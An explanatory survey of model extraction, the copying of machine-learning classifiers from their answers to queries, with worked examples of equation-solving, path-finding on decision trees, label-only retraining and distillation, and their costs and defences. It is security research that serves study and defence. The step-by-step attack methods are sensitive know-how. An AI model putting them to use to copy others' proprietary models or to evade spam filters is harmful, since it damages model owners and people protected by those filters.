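# Model extraction through query access, and whether rebuilding a model as a user is stealing

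## What a user of a model can see, and what there is to copy

Model extraction is the practice of copying a machine-learning model, or recovering its parameters or other properties, from its answers to chosen inputs. The subject exists because companies offer models as remote services, where a customer sends an input and receives an output while the program, parameters and training data stay on the company's machines. Security researchers call this black-box access, or user-level access. The model being queried is the target model, and the model built from its answers is the copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that almost anyone may be able to query a model that its owner regards as confidential. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, surveyed more than a hundred papers on attacks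 and defences and found that, apart from one early work from 2005, the main body of research began in 2016. Many of these papers use the term "model stealing", although whether extraction is stealing is a separate question from whether it works.

### The function and the numbers that compute it

Most of the research is about classifiers, which are functions that take an input, usually a list of numbers, and assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the list has 3,072 entries, and the classes might be "cat", "dog" and "car". The definition doesn't specify how the classifier gets from the input to the class, so a decision tree and a neural network could compute the same function.

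A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a list of biases, and passes every result through a fixed non-linear function. In a ReLU network, the kind that most of this research attacks, that function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the architecture, which is the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, from the parameters, which are the weights and biases. One target network in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) takes 3,072 inputs, has three hidden layers of 256 neurons and one of 64, and produces 10 outputs. Six numbers are enough to describe its architecture, but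 it has 935,370 parameters.

Different parameters can compute the same function. For example, a hidden neuron with incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3·ReLU(2x − 1) to the output. Doubling the incoming weight and bias and halving the outgoing weight gives 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2), which has the same value at every x (at x = 2, both equal 9). Reordering the neurons of a layer, together with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a hidden layer of d neurons has d! equivalent orderings (3,628,800 for ten neurons) and one free positive scaling factor for each neuron. Reordering works whatever non-linear function the neurons use, but free rescaling needs one like ReLU and fails for smooth S-shaped ones such as the sigmoid.

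*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody can recover the exact weights of a ReLU network from its inputs and outputs alone. Queries can't fully determine the architecture either, since an owner could add a neuron that never contributes to the output and no query would detect it. At most, queries can identify a family of networks that behave alike.

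This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a copy whose neurons are in a different order gives the same answers, and customers pay for the answers. The copy need not be a neural network at all. *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability* (Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García, 2025) describes a way to rewrite a whole network as a tensor train, a product of small tensors with one for each input variable. The method needs only black-box access and a small set of sample points. A network's outputs can also reveal a lot about its parameters. Carlini and colleagues cite Fefferman's result from the 1990s that complete knowledge of a sigmoid network's outputs determines its architecture and weights, up to unavoidable symmetries. His proof gave no workable procedure for finding them.

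### From a label to the logits

How much of the function a user sees in one answer depends on what the service returns. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit wins. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax formula, which replaces each logit z by exp(z) and divides by the sum over all classes. Suppose that a photograph produces logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for car. The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 0.37, their sum is about 75.1, and the probabilities come out at 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of output, which look like this for the photograph:

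| What the service returns | Answer for the photograph | What the user still cannot tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label | cat | Whether dog came close |
| Label and its score | cat 0.727 | How the other 0.273 divides between dog and car |
| Top two scores | cat 0.727, dog 0.268 | Nothing further about the probabilities, because car must have 0.005; with 1,000 classes, the other 998 scores |
| All probabilities | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 | A constant added to every logit |
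| Logits | 4, 3, −1 | The parameters that produced them |

Most of the information is lost at the top of the table, where the user sees only a hard label. A photograph with logits of 9, −5 and −5 would also come back as "cat", and so would one with 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99. With two possible classes, a hard label carries one bit of information per query, as Carlini and colleagues note. With 1,000 classes, it carries at most just under ten bits.

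A user who sees probabilities instead of logits loses only one number, because adding the same amount, say 100, to each of the three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is one of many such symmetries in Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The user can still calculate the differences between the logits. For example, the logarithm of 0.727/0.268 is about 1, which is the difference between the logits for cat and dog. According to Carlini and colleagues, several earlier attacks relied on logits with 64-bit precision, so a service that rounded its probabilities to three places, as the table does, would disclose much less than one that returned them unrounded.

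### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the chosen class changes. The boundary between cat and dog consists of the images for which those two logits are equal and larger than the rest. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) assigns exact ties to the class numbered first. If a service returns only hard labels, the boundary and the class on each side of it are all that a user can see of the function.

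A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a huge number of cells. Inside each cell every neuron stays either on or off, so the logits are linear functions of the input and the decision boundary is flat. The boundary typically bends where it crosses into another cell, because some neuron has switched. Carlini and colleagues use this to explain what a label conceals. Someone who sees logits can move an input along a straight line and detect each point at which a neuron switches, because the slope of the output changes abruptly there. With only labels, the same person would see "dog" through any number of switches and notice a change only when the label became "car".

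Finding one boundary point from labels is still easy. A user can start with one image the model labels "cat" and another it labels "dog", query the image halfway between them, keep the half of the interval where the label changes, and repeat. Twenty queries shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. Scores shorten the search because, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) observes, similar high probabilities for two classes suggest that the input lies near the boundary between them. But a real image classifier's input space has thousands of dimensions, and one boundary point reveals very little about the rest of the boundary.

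### The query budget and what the copier knows already

A copier's query budget is the number of queries they can make. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, say it is limited by rate limits and cost. When Tramèr and colleagues looked at prices in 2016, Google's minimum for models that customers offered to one another was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, or $500 for a million. Rate limits can also slow a copier down. In an example from Oliynyk and colleagues, a copier with no money needs 3,000 queries from a service that allows 1,000 free ones a day, so collecting the answers takes three days. An owner who monitors traffic may also notice a copier who sends many queries.

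The term "black-box access" describes only what the service reveals, and papers that use it differ a great deal in what they assume the copier knew beforehand. The clearest difference is over the architecture. Shen and colleagues report that almost all attacks that recover parameters with methods from cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers, assume the copier knows the architecture, and they present their own work as the first practical demonstration on deep networks without that assumption. The assumption can be realistic. Jagielski and colleagues mention that many image classifiers and language models start from a public pretrained model, and a copier who can guess which one already knows much of the design. At the other extreme, the copier may not even know the exact inputs to the model. A service may turn an English text into word counts before passing it to the classifier, and Tramèr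 and colleagues treat such indirect queries as a separate case.

Most methods also need inputs to send to the target, and inputs that resemble its training data work better. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish four kinds of data. Original data comes from the target's own training set. Problem-domain data has a similar distribution, such as other people's faces for a face recogniser. Non-problem-domain data shares only the format, such as arbitrary photographs. Artificial data ranges from random noise to the output of a generative model. A copier with the original data is the strongest, although they concede that it may be unrealistic to assume a copier has it. Artificial data has no fixed place in the ranking because its usefulness depends on how the copier made it.

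Because a copier may already have the knowledge to do the task, a copy's high agreement with its target is weak evidence of how much the copier learned from the target's answers, unless one also knows how well the copier would have done without them. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the target had trained on 1 billion Instagram images, and the copier had the 1.3 million public photographs of ImageNet, a standard labeled collection. A large network trained on the target's answers to all of these photographs agreed with the target 96.2% of the time, on a lenient measure that looks at the top five classes. The same network, trained on the public labels without querying the target, agreed 95.1% of the time. Most of that agreement comes from two competent models doing the same task.

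### Distillation

Training one model on the outputs of another is an ordinary engineering technique. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named it distillation and used it to move what a large model, or a group of models, had learned into a single small one that takes less computation to run. They drew the distinction between parameters and function, arguing that a model's knowledge is better viewed as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors" than as the parameter values people too readily identify it with.

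Hinton and colleagues train on scores because the probabilities given to wrong answers carry information. A classifier may give an image of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A hard label omits this comparison. Because such probabilities are often too small to influence training, they divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 5, the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005 become roughly 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17.

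They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained in the usual way and without regularisation (measures against overfitting), made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened scores, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they raised its bias towards 3s, by an amount tuned on the test set, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in that set. It had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the scores that the large network gave to other digits.

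The owner of a model can soften its scores directly. An outsider who receives all the probabilities can do the same by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of the Instagram model this way, with T = 1.5. The method cannot be used on hard labels, which do not include probabilities.

### Reasons for wanting a copy

The obvious motive for copying a model is money. Someone who holds a copy no longer pays for each query, and Tramèr and colleagues observe that this can undermine a provider that expects to recover its training costs from later charges. A copy can also help someone prepare another attack. A spammer can test messages against a private copy of a filter until one passes, and a copy may make it easier to infer facts about the people in the training data. Other uses do no obvious harm. Zhao, Li and colleagues mention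 security auditing, and Pareja Monturiol and colleagues rebuild networks to make them easier to interpret and to remove traces of training data from their parameters.

These mixed motives leave open how much of a model's function its labels reveal, and when taking that function is an attack. On the first question, Carlini and colleagues report that the shape of the decision boundary was enough to recover the 935,370 parameters of one network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that a single neuron which is almost always active can block such an attack, because the difficulty of finding an input that makes it inactive grows exponentially with depth. On the second, Oliynyk and colleagues include harm in their description of model stealing, which obtains its results "to the detriment of the lawful model owner". Hinton and colleagues, by contrast,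 applied distillation to a speech recogniser belonging to their own employer. An owner who could see only the queries might have trouble telling stealing from distillation of this kind.

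## Rebuilding simple classifiers from their answers, 2005 to 2016

The first copiers in this literature were spammers. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines how a spammer could get a message past a filter by testing messages on it. Previous work had assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek thought was rarely true. Their spammer starts with one blocked message and one that gets through, can test others, and learns only whether the filter blocks each one. Learning theorists call such a test a membership query, and the yes-or-no answer is called a hard label.

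This spammer wants a message that passes the filter and differs as little as possible from the ideal sales pitch, by a measure such as the number of words changed, and doesn't need a copy of the filter. But for linear classifiers, a common kind, Lowd and Meek's method finds that message by first working out the filter's weights, and Oliynyk and colleagues therefore count it as the earliest model-stealing attack. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With two features, its decision boundary is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface.

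### Finding a straight boundary from labels

Take a classifier with two features that answers "positive" when 3x + 4y − 10 is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. A user who doesn't know the numbers 3, 4 and −10 queries the origin and gets "negative", then queries (8, 0) and gets "positive", so the boundary must cross the x-axis between them. The halfway point (4, 0) is positive, since 12 − 10 = 2, so the crossing lies between 0 and 4. The points (2, 0) and (3, 0) are negative and (3.5, 0) is positive, which narrows the range to between 3 and 3.5. Ten halving queries in all narrow it to a width of 8/1,024, or about 0.008, around the true crossing at 3.33. Ten more on the y-axis, between the origin and (0, 8), find the crossing at 2.5 to the same precision.

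The boundary crosses the x-axis where y is zero, so the weight on x times 3.33 equals the threshold. On the y-axis, the weight on y times 2.5 equals the same threshold. If the user sets the threshold to 1, the weights are 0.3 and 0.4, and the copy is 0.3x + 0.4y − 1, which is the target divided by 10. The two formulas are positive at exactly the same points, so labels can't reveal the factor of 10, and a user who only wants labels doesn't need it. After ten queries on each axis, the user knows that the ratio of the two weights is between 0.749 and 0.754 (the true value is 0.75), so the copy and target can still disagree in a sliver along the line.

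Searching along the axes fails if the boundary misses one of them, so Lowd and Meek's general procedure starts with the blocked input and the input that passed. The spammer changes the features of the blocked input one at a time to match the other. The label must flip at some point, and the feature whose change flips it must have a nonzero weight. Lowd and Meek call the inputs just before and after the flip a sign witness, because they differ only in that feature and so show whether its weight is positive or negative. The spammer sets that weight to 1 or −1, bisects to a point next to the boundary, steps one unit back from it, and measures how far each other feature must move to flip the label. In the example, stepping back from (3.33, 0) leads to (2.33, 0), where y must rise by 0.75 to flip the label. The weight on y is therefore 1/0.75, or 4/3, times the weight on x.

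Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure finds every weight to within any chosen factor, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, it takes at least 11 queries per weight.

Bisection needs features that can take intermediate values, but most of a spam filter's features only record whether a word is in the message. For such yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Evading the filter was easier than copying it. When every changed word counts equally, their method is guaranteed to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the runs, the number of changes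 was within 17% of the minimum, and the median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the search couldn't start because swapping words between the bodies of the two messages didn't flip the label.

### Solving for the parameters

Eleven years later, Tramèr and colleagues examined commercial services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, a smaller company that hosts machine-learning models. All four returned scores with many digits, which reveal much more than a label does. With those scores, a user can extract a logistic regression, one of the most widely used classifiers, using school algebra.

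A two-class logistic regression computes the same weighted sum as a linear classifier, z = w·x + β, where w is the list of weights, x the input and β a constant. It then converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion, so each answer gives one linear equation, w·x + β = ln(p/(1 − p)), in which the user knows x and p. If the input has d features, d + 1 queries are enough to find the d weights and β, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

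Suppose the classifier 3x + 4y − 10 is a logistic regression that returns its probabilities. The user queries (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 1) and receives 0.7311, 0.5 and 0.9526. Undoing the conversion gives 1, 0 and 3, and the three equations are:

- w₁ + 2w₂ + β = 1
- 2w₁ + w₂ + β = 0
- 3w₁ + w₂ + β = 3

Subtracting the second from the third gives w₁ = 3. Subtracting the first from the second gives w₁ − w₂ = −1, so w₂ = 4, and then β = −10. Three queries recover all the parameters, including the common scale, whereas more than twenty label queries gave only an approximate ratio. The user can also choose all three inputs in advance and send them together.

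Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions that they had trained on public data sets. They compared each copy with its target on data held back from training and on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. Every copy agreed with its target on all of these inputs. Copying took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Recovering the parameters takes d + 1 queries whether the model was trained on a hundred records or a million.

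With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, because the softmax formula makes each probability depend on the sums for all the classes. The copier has to search numerically for parameters that reproduce the observed probabilities. With a standard penalty on large weights, the error for a softmax regression (logistic regression with several classes) has only one minimum, so the search can't get stuck at a worse one. One such model, which sorted census records into five classes, had 530 parameters, and a copy built from 530 queries agreed with it on every tested input.

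A neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, trained on the same data, was harder to copy. It had 2,225 parameters, and its error surface had local minima where the search could settle on the wrong function. With 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.68% of the held-out data and 97.23% of the random inputs. Five times as many queries raised both figures above 99.9%.

These attacks assume that the copier knows what kind of model the target is. To test a wrong guess, Tramèr and colleagues extracted the 530-parameter regression as if it were a neural network. The copy had 111,005 parameters, and extracting it took ten times as many queries. It matched the target on 99.5% of labels, which would be enough for most uses, so knowing the model type mainly saves queries and makes the match exact.

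A copy can also reduce the number of queries needed for a later attack on the training data. One attack reconstructs a recognisable face from a face recogniser's scores, using about 20,600 queries per person, or around 800,000 for the 40 people in one data set. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the recogniser and then reconstructed all 40 faces from their copy, with about a twentieth as many queries to the original model.

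### Tracing the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree tests one input feature at a time, for example whether a size is at most 40, and follows the results down its branches to a leaf, which holds a label and a score. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, so there is no smooth formula to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score to identify the leaf. Two leaves labeled "approve" often have different scores, and a copier who sees the score change knows the input has moved to another leaf.

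"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" illustrates its path-finding attack with a decision tree that tests size and colour. The copier queries a red object of size 50 and notes which leaf it reaches. Keeping the colour fixed, the copier tries sizes 0 and 100, which reach two other leaves, then bisects to find that the original leaf covers sizes above 40 and up to 60. The copier also tries every other colour at size 50 and finds that only red reaches the original leaf. The copier now has the complete rule for that leaf and a list of inputs that lead to new leaves, and repeats the procedure on each input until no unexplored leaves remain.

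The attack misses a split when the leaves on both sides of it have the same label and score. A public BigML tree that predicts how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The copy agreed with it on 92.45% of the held-out data and 86.40% of random inputs. A copier could close most of this gap because BigML also accepted inputs with missing values. When the tree reached a test on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the score at that point and the name of the feature. A copier could therefore send an empty input, learn what the tree tests first, and work down from the top. This version of the attack extracted the steak tree perfectly with 4,013 queries. On all eight public trees that Tramèr and colleagues tried, it reached at least 99.65% agreement on both measures.

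Path-finding can take many queries even when it works. Extracting a tree that predicts a US state from tax records took 101,057 queries, or 29,609 when queries could leave values out. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper on extracting trees through hardware side channels, re-ran the 2016 attack for comparison. The attack extracted one tree perfectly but needed so many queries for another that it exceeded the experiment's time limit.

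Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) point out in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that a tag for each leaf is also a strong assumption. Their method instead uses counterfactual explanations, each of which gives the nearest input that would have received another label. Each explanation reveals a threshold at which the label changes. The copier splits the input space there and repeats the process in both parts, until each part has only one label. Khouna and colleagues prove that the copy is exact for single trees and for random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees. In the worst case, though, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds on each feature.

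### The tests on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also ran their attacks over the internet against models hosted by Amazon and BigML. They trained all the target models themselves, in their own accounts, as stand-ins for other people's models. Every copy in the table matched its target on 100% of the tested inputs.

| Service and model | Data set | Queries | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
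| Amazon, logistic regression | Circles (2 classes) | 278 | 28 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Iris (3 classes) | 644 | 68 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Digits (10 classes) | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult income (2 classes) | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML, decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The most expensive Amazon model cost $0.15 to extract. Most of the time went on waiting for the services to respond.

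Amazon's models were harder to copy than a plain logistic regression, because by default the service transformed each input before classifying it. For example, it sorted numbers into bins and did not publish the bin edges. The researchers found the edges by bisection, since the score jumps when a number moves into the next bin. Amazon also set any feature missing from a query to zero, so they could fill in one feature at a time and get equations with a single unknown. Where the documentation didn't explain how the service worked, they guessed, attempted an extraction and checked whether the copy agreed with the original. In this way they learned, among other things, that Amazon used softmax regression.

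On BigML's blog, atakancetinsoy (2016), in *Hype or Reality?*, called many of the results obvious. The post argued that any model open to queries is a "data labeling API", and that enough labelled data will always reproduce a model to some degree, just as anyone who looks up enough air fares can work out an airline's pricing. Thomas Ristenpart, one of Tramèr's co-authors, agreed about the attack. "In hindsight, it was just blatantly obvious," he said in Quartz's *Stealing an AI algorithm and its underlying data*. But the general point about labelled data leaves open how many queries a copy requires. The finding that 41 queries are enough to copy a typical logistic regression exactly is much stronger than the claim that some number of queries will produce a rough imitation.

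BigML also denied any threat to its business. Owners could already download their own models, and no customer was yet charging others for predictions, the market the attack would have damaged. This is a fair objection to the more alarming reading of the results. The suggestion that an owner could deter copying by charging more per prediction is weaker. Honest customers would pay the higher price too, so copying the German Credit tree saves money for anyone who needs more than 1,150 predictions, whatever the price.

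The company also suggested using random forests instead of single trees, and detecting and slowing down users who search the input space systematically. Tramèr and colleagues had also suspected that forests would be harder to copy, though they had not tested any. Monitoring seems more promising against path-finding, which changes one feature at a time, than against equation solving, which needs only a few dozen random inputs.

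### Extraction from labels alone

The obvious response is to stop returning scores. Tramèr and colleagues, who use "steal" to mean duplicating what a model does, tested this with two groups of attacks that use only hard labels.

The first was Lowd and Meek's search, which they extended to some classifiers with curved boundaries. The boundary x² + y² = 4 is a circle in x and y, but it becomes a straight line if the copier treats x² and y² as the features, so the original search works. The extension covers support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples) if their boundaries are polynomials. It doesn't cover the more common variety based on radial basis functions, because that would require infinitely many new features.

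The other attacks are forms of retraining. The copier collects labels from the target and trains a new model of the same type on them. What varies is the choice of inputs:

- **Uniform queries** are random points from the whole input space.
- **Line-search queries** use bisection to find points close to the target's boundary.
- **Adaptive queries** come in rounds. The copier trains a first copy on random points, picks new points where that copy is least certain, asks the target for their labels and retrains.

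On two-class logistic regressions, Lowd and Meek's search needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as equation solving. Adaptive retraining needed fewer queries, reaching over 99% agreement after an average of 827. It also worked when the service transformed the inputs first. Lowd and Meek's search fails in that case because the copier can no longer vary each feature freely.

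Lowd and Meek's search doesn't apply to models with more than two classes, so Tramèr and colleagues compared only the retraining strategies on those models. Adaptive queries again did best. Line searches did no better than random points, possibly because the copier had to divide them among several boundaries. For neural networks, neither adaptive queries nor line searches did much better than random points. The table compares the average number of queries with and without scores.

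| Target | With scores | Agreement | Labels only | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.16% on held-out data, 98.24% on random inputs |

Support vector machines return no probabilities, so they could not be copied by solving equations. For those with radial-basis kernels, retraining produced copies that agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs, after 2,050 queries on average.

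Agreement on held-out data somewhat overstates how closely a copy matches the original across all inputs. For the softmax regressions, copies made with all three strategies had fewer errors on held-out data than on random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that real examples tend to lie far from the boundaries, where even a rough copy gets the label right. A copier who wants to classify ordinary inputs can tolerate errors near a boundary, but someone who plans to move an input just across it needs the copy to be accurate there.

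### Does withholding scores protect a model?

Withholding confidence scores stops equation solving, because without p there is nothing to put into ln(p/(1 − p)). *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) notes that the attack needs these scores, but a table in the same survey lists the 2016 paper as an attack for which labels suffice. That fits the retraining attacks, so a reader who relied only on the survey's first statement would overestimate the defence.

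Hiding the scores only makes regressions more expensive to copy. At Google's minimum rate in 2016, copying an average softmax regression cost $0.13 for 260 queries with scores, or $13 for 26,000 queries with labels only. The higher cost makes copying pointless for a customer who needs a few thousand predictions, but not for one who needs a million.

Decision trees differ because path-finding relies on the scores to tell leaves apart. Tramèr and colleagues did not test label-only attacks on trees. They didn't expect retraining to work well, since the algorithms that train trees choose each split greedily and may well build a different tree. An older method from learning theory recovers trees from labels, but only if every feature is yes-or-no, and the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. The evidence in 2016 suggested that hiding a tree's scores gave its owner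 real protection.

Rounding the scores is a milder measure, and honest users might mind it less. In the three-query example, a service that rounded to two decimal places would return 0.73, 0.50 and 0.95. The same algebra then gives about 2.94x + 3.94y − 9.83, whose boundary crosses the axes at 3.34 and 2.49 instead of 3.33 and 2.50. That is about as accurate as the boundary found with more than twenty label queries. Tramèr and colleagues found much the same for softmax regressions. Rounding to four or five places had no effect on the attack, and rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than any attack that used labels alone. Even rounding to three or four places spoiled the attack on most of the classification trees, because more leaves ended up with identical scores. Rounding did not protect regression trees, which output a number instead of a class, because in the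 trees tested that number was different in every leaf.

The case for hiding scores is stronger for neural networks than for regressions. The label-only copies took about 20 times as many queries as the score-based ones and matched their targets less closely. These networks had only one hidden layer, and recovering the parameters of deep networks from labels took other methods and several more years. At Google's rate, 108,200 queries come to about $54. Tramèr and colleagues thought that a larger budget might improve the copies, but doubted that copying would then be cheaper than paying for predictions. A spammer or an intruder wouldn't make that comparison, because they want a copy to help them get past the filter.

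## Training a copy on the target's labels, 2017 to 2025

In 2016, copying a network with one hidden layer from its labels took more than 100,000 queries. In *Copycat CNN* (2018), Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues doubted that the 2016 methods would scale to image classifiers, many of which have dozens of layers and millions of parameters. Retraining did scale, with little change to the procedure except in the choice of inputs. A survey by Oliynyk and colleagues found that the vast majority of extraction attacks now train a copy on the target's answers. Researchers still disagree about how much of a copy's skill comes from the target and how much the copier already had.

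### The procedure

A copier who receives only labels works like this:

1. Collect unlabelled inputs in the right format, for example a folder of photographs.
2. Send them to the target and record the label that comes back for each.
3. Train a network on these pairs, treating the target's labels as the correct answers.
4. Look for inputs about which this copy is uncertain, ask the target for their labels, and train again.
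5. Stop when more labels no longer raise the agreement between copy and target, measured on labelled inputs kept out of the training.

Step 4 is the adaptive querying of 2016, usually called active learning. Suppose the copy gives one photograph probabilities of 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for dog, and another 0.99 and 0.01. The target will probably label the second a cat, and the copy will learn almost nothing from that. The target's label for the first is more useful because the copy's prediction was nearly evenly split. In ordinary active learning, a human expert supplies these labels. Many copiers skip this step and have the target label one large batch.

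The procedure needs no knowledge of the target's parameters because training adjusts only the copy's. For each input, the training program compares the copy's probabilities with the target's label, calculates how each of the copy's parameters contributed to the mismatch, and adjusts them to reduce it. The calculation uses only the target's label, so the copy can have a different architecture. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that most of the methods had worked across different architectures. People have used the same steps to copy text classifiers and commercial language models, where the process is called distillation.

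Many copiers start with a network that someone else has trained on ImageNet and replace its last layer with one that has an output for each of the target's classes. The network can already detect edges, textures and shapes, so copiers only need the target's labels to train it to match those features to classes.

### From digits to unrelated photographs

A copier has to choose which inputs to send, because there are too many to try them all. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible versions, a number with 237 digits. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried random noise and found that their copies did not learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was built for.

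The method that Papernot and colleagues presented at a conference in 2017 starts with a very small set, such as ten images of each handwritten digit. The copier trains a first copy on the target's labels for these 100 images, then makes one new image from each. For every pixel, the copier calculates whether brightening it would raise or lower the copy's score for the label that the target gave. The copier brightens the pixel by a fixed step if that would raise the score, and darkens it by the same step if brightening would lower the score. With a step of 0.1, an image of two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2 might become 0.6 and 0.1. The copier then asks the target to label the new images, adds them to the set and retrains. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the copier needs more labels in directions where the output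 is changing, because those labels help trace the decision boundary.

They wanted the copy so they could design adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the examples they designed on their copy. When they used simple logistic regressions as copies, a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the examples and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. The type and size of the copy's layers made relatively little difference.

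These rates don't show how often copy and target agree on ordinary images. Correia-Silva and colleagues put the copy's accuracy on digits at a little over 80%, which is poor for such an easy task. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, says such copies have low accuracy because they are only meant to approximate the boundary. The method has also had little success beyond small data sets, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

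Correia-Silva and colleagues took the opposite approach and sent the target about 3.4 million photographs that had nothing to do with its task. The images came from ImageNet and Microsoft's COCO collection, and the researchers discarded any labels that came with them. Their targets recognised seven facial expressions, everyday objects, and pedestrian crossings in satellite pictures. An expression classifier given a photograph of a bridge must still label it "happy", "angry" or one of the other five expressions. That label shows which side of the target's decision boundary the image falls on, even though it is useless as a description of the bridge.

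The copies reached at least 93.7% of their targets' performance, and at least 98.6% after further training on images from the right domain. These are ratios, so a copy at 93.7% of a target with 90% accuracy would itself have an accuracy of 84.3%. A copy of Microsoft's Azure Emotion service, which the researchers had not trained, reached 97.3% of its performance. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, *Attackers Can Do Better* gives the accuracy as 94.0% for the copy and 95.3% for the target. (It files this result under attacks that use probabilities, but Correia-Silva and colleagues describe a target that returns only labels.)

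Two features of the experiments made copying easier. The copies had the same architecture as their targets, and the "unrelated" images were partly related when the task was recognising objects, because ImageNet contains many cats, dogs and lorries.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) also used photographs from ImageNet, but thousands rather than millions. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli and colleagues, 2019), the copier in this method doesn't know the architecture, the training data or even what the classes mean, but the service must return the probabilities of all classes. The copier can pick photographs at random or let a reinforcement-learning program choose the ones that seem to help most. The target models classified birds, indoor scenes, everyday objects and signs of diabetic eye disease.

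Atli and colleagues used the method with 100,000 photographs to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. The target's accuracy was 94.6% and the copy's was 88.2%. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) adds that the method performed well provided that both target and copy had started from pretrained networks. The method remains a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks.

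Active learning is meant to make better use of a limited number of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explored its connection with extraction in 2020, for linear models that return labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists an active-learning attack, on deep networks, which chose its queries from unrelated photographs. The copy agreed with its CIFAR-10 target on 64.23% of test images with 10,000 labels, 78.36% with 30,000, and 84.99% with 120,000, so the last 90,000 labels added less than seven percentage points.

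### Copying without any images

Data-free methods don't require the copier to have real images. A second network, the generator, creates the queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests one such method, by Truong and colleagues. The generator learns to produce images on which the copy and the target disagree, while the copy learns to match the target on those images. Training uses about 20 million queries.

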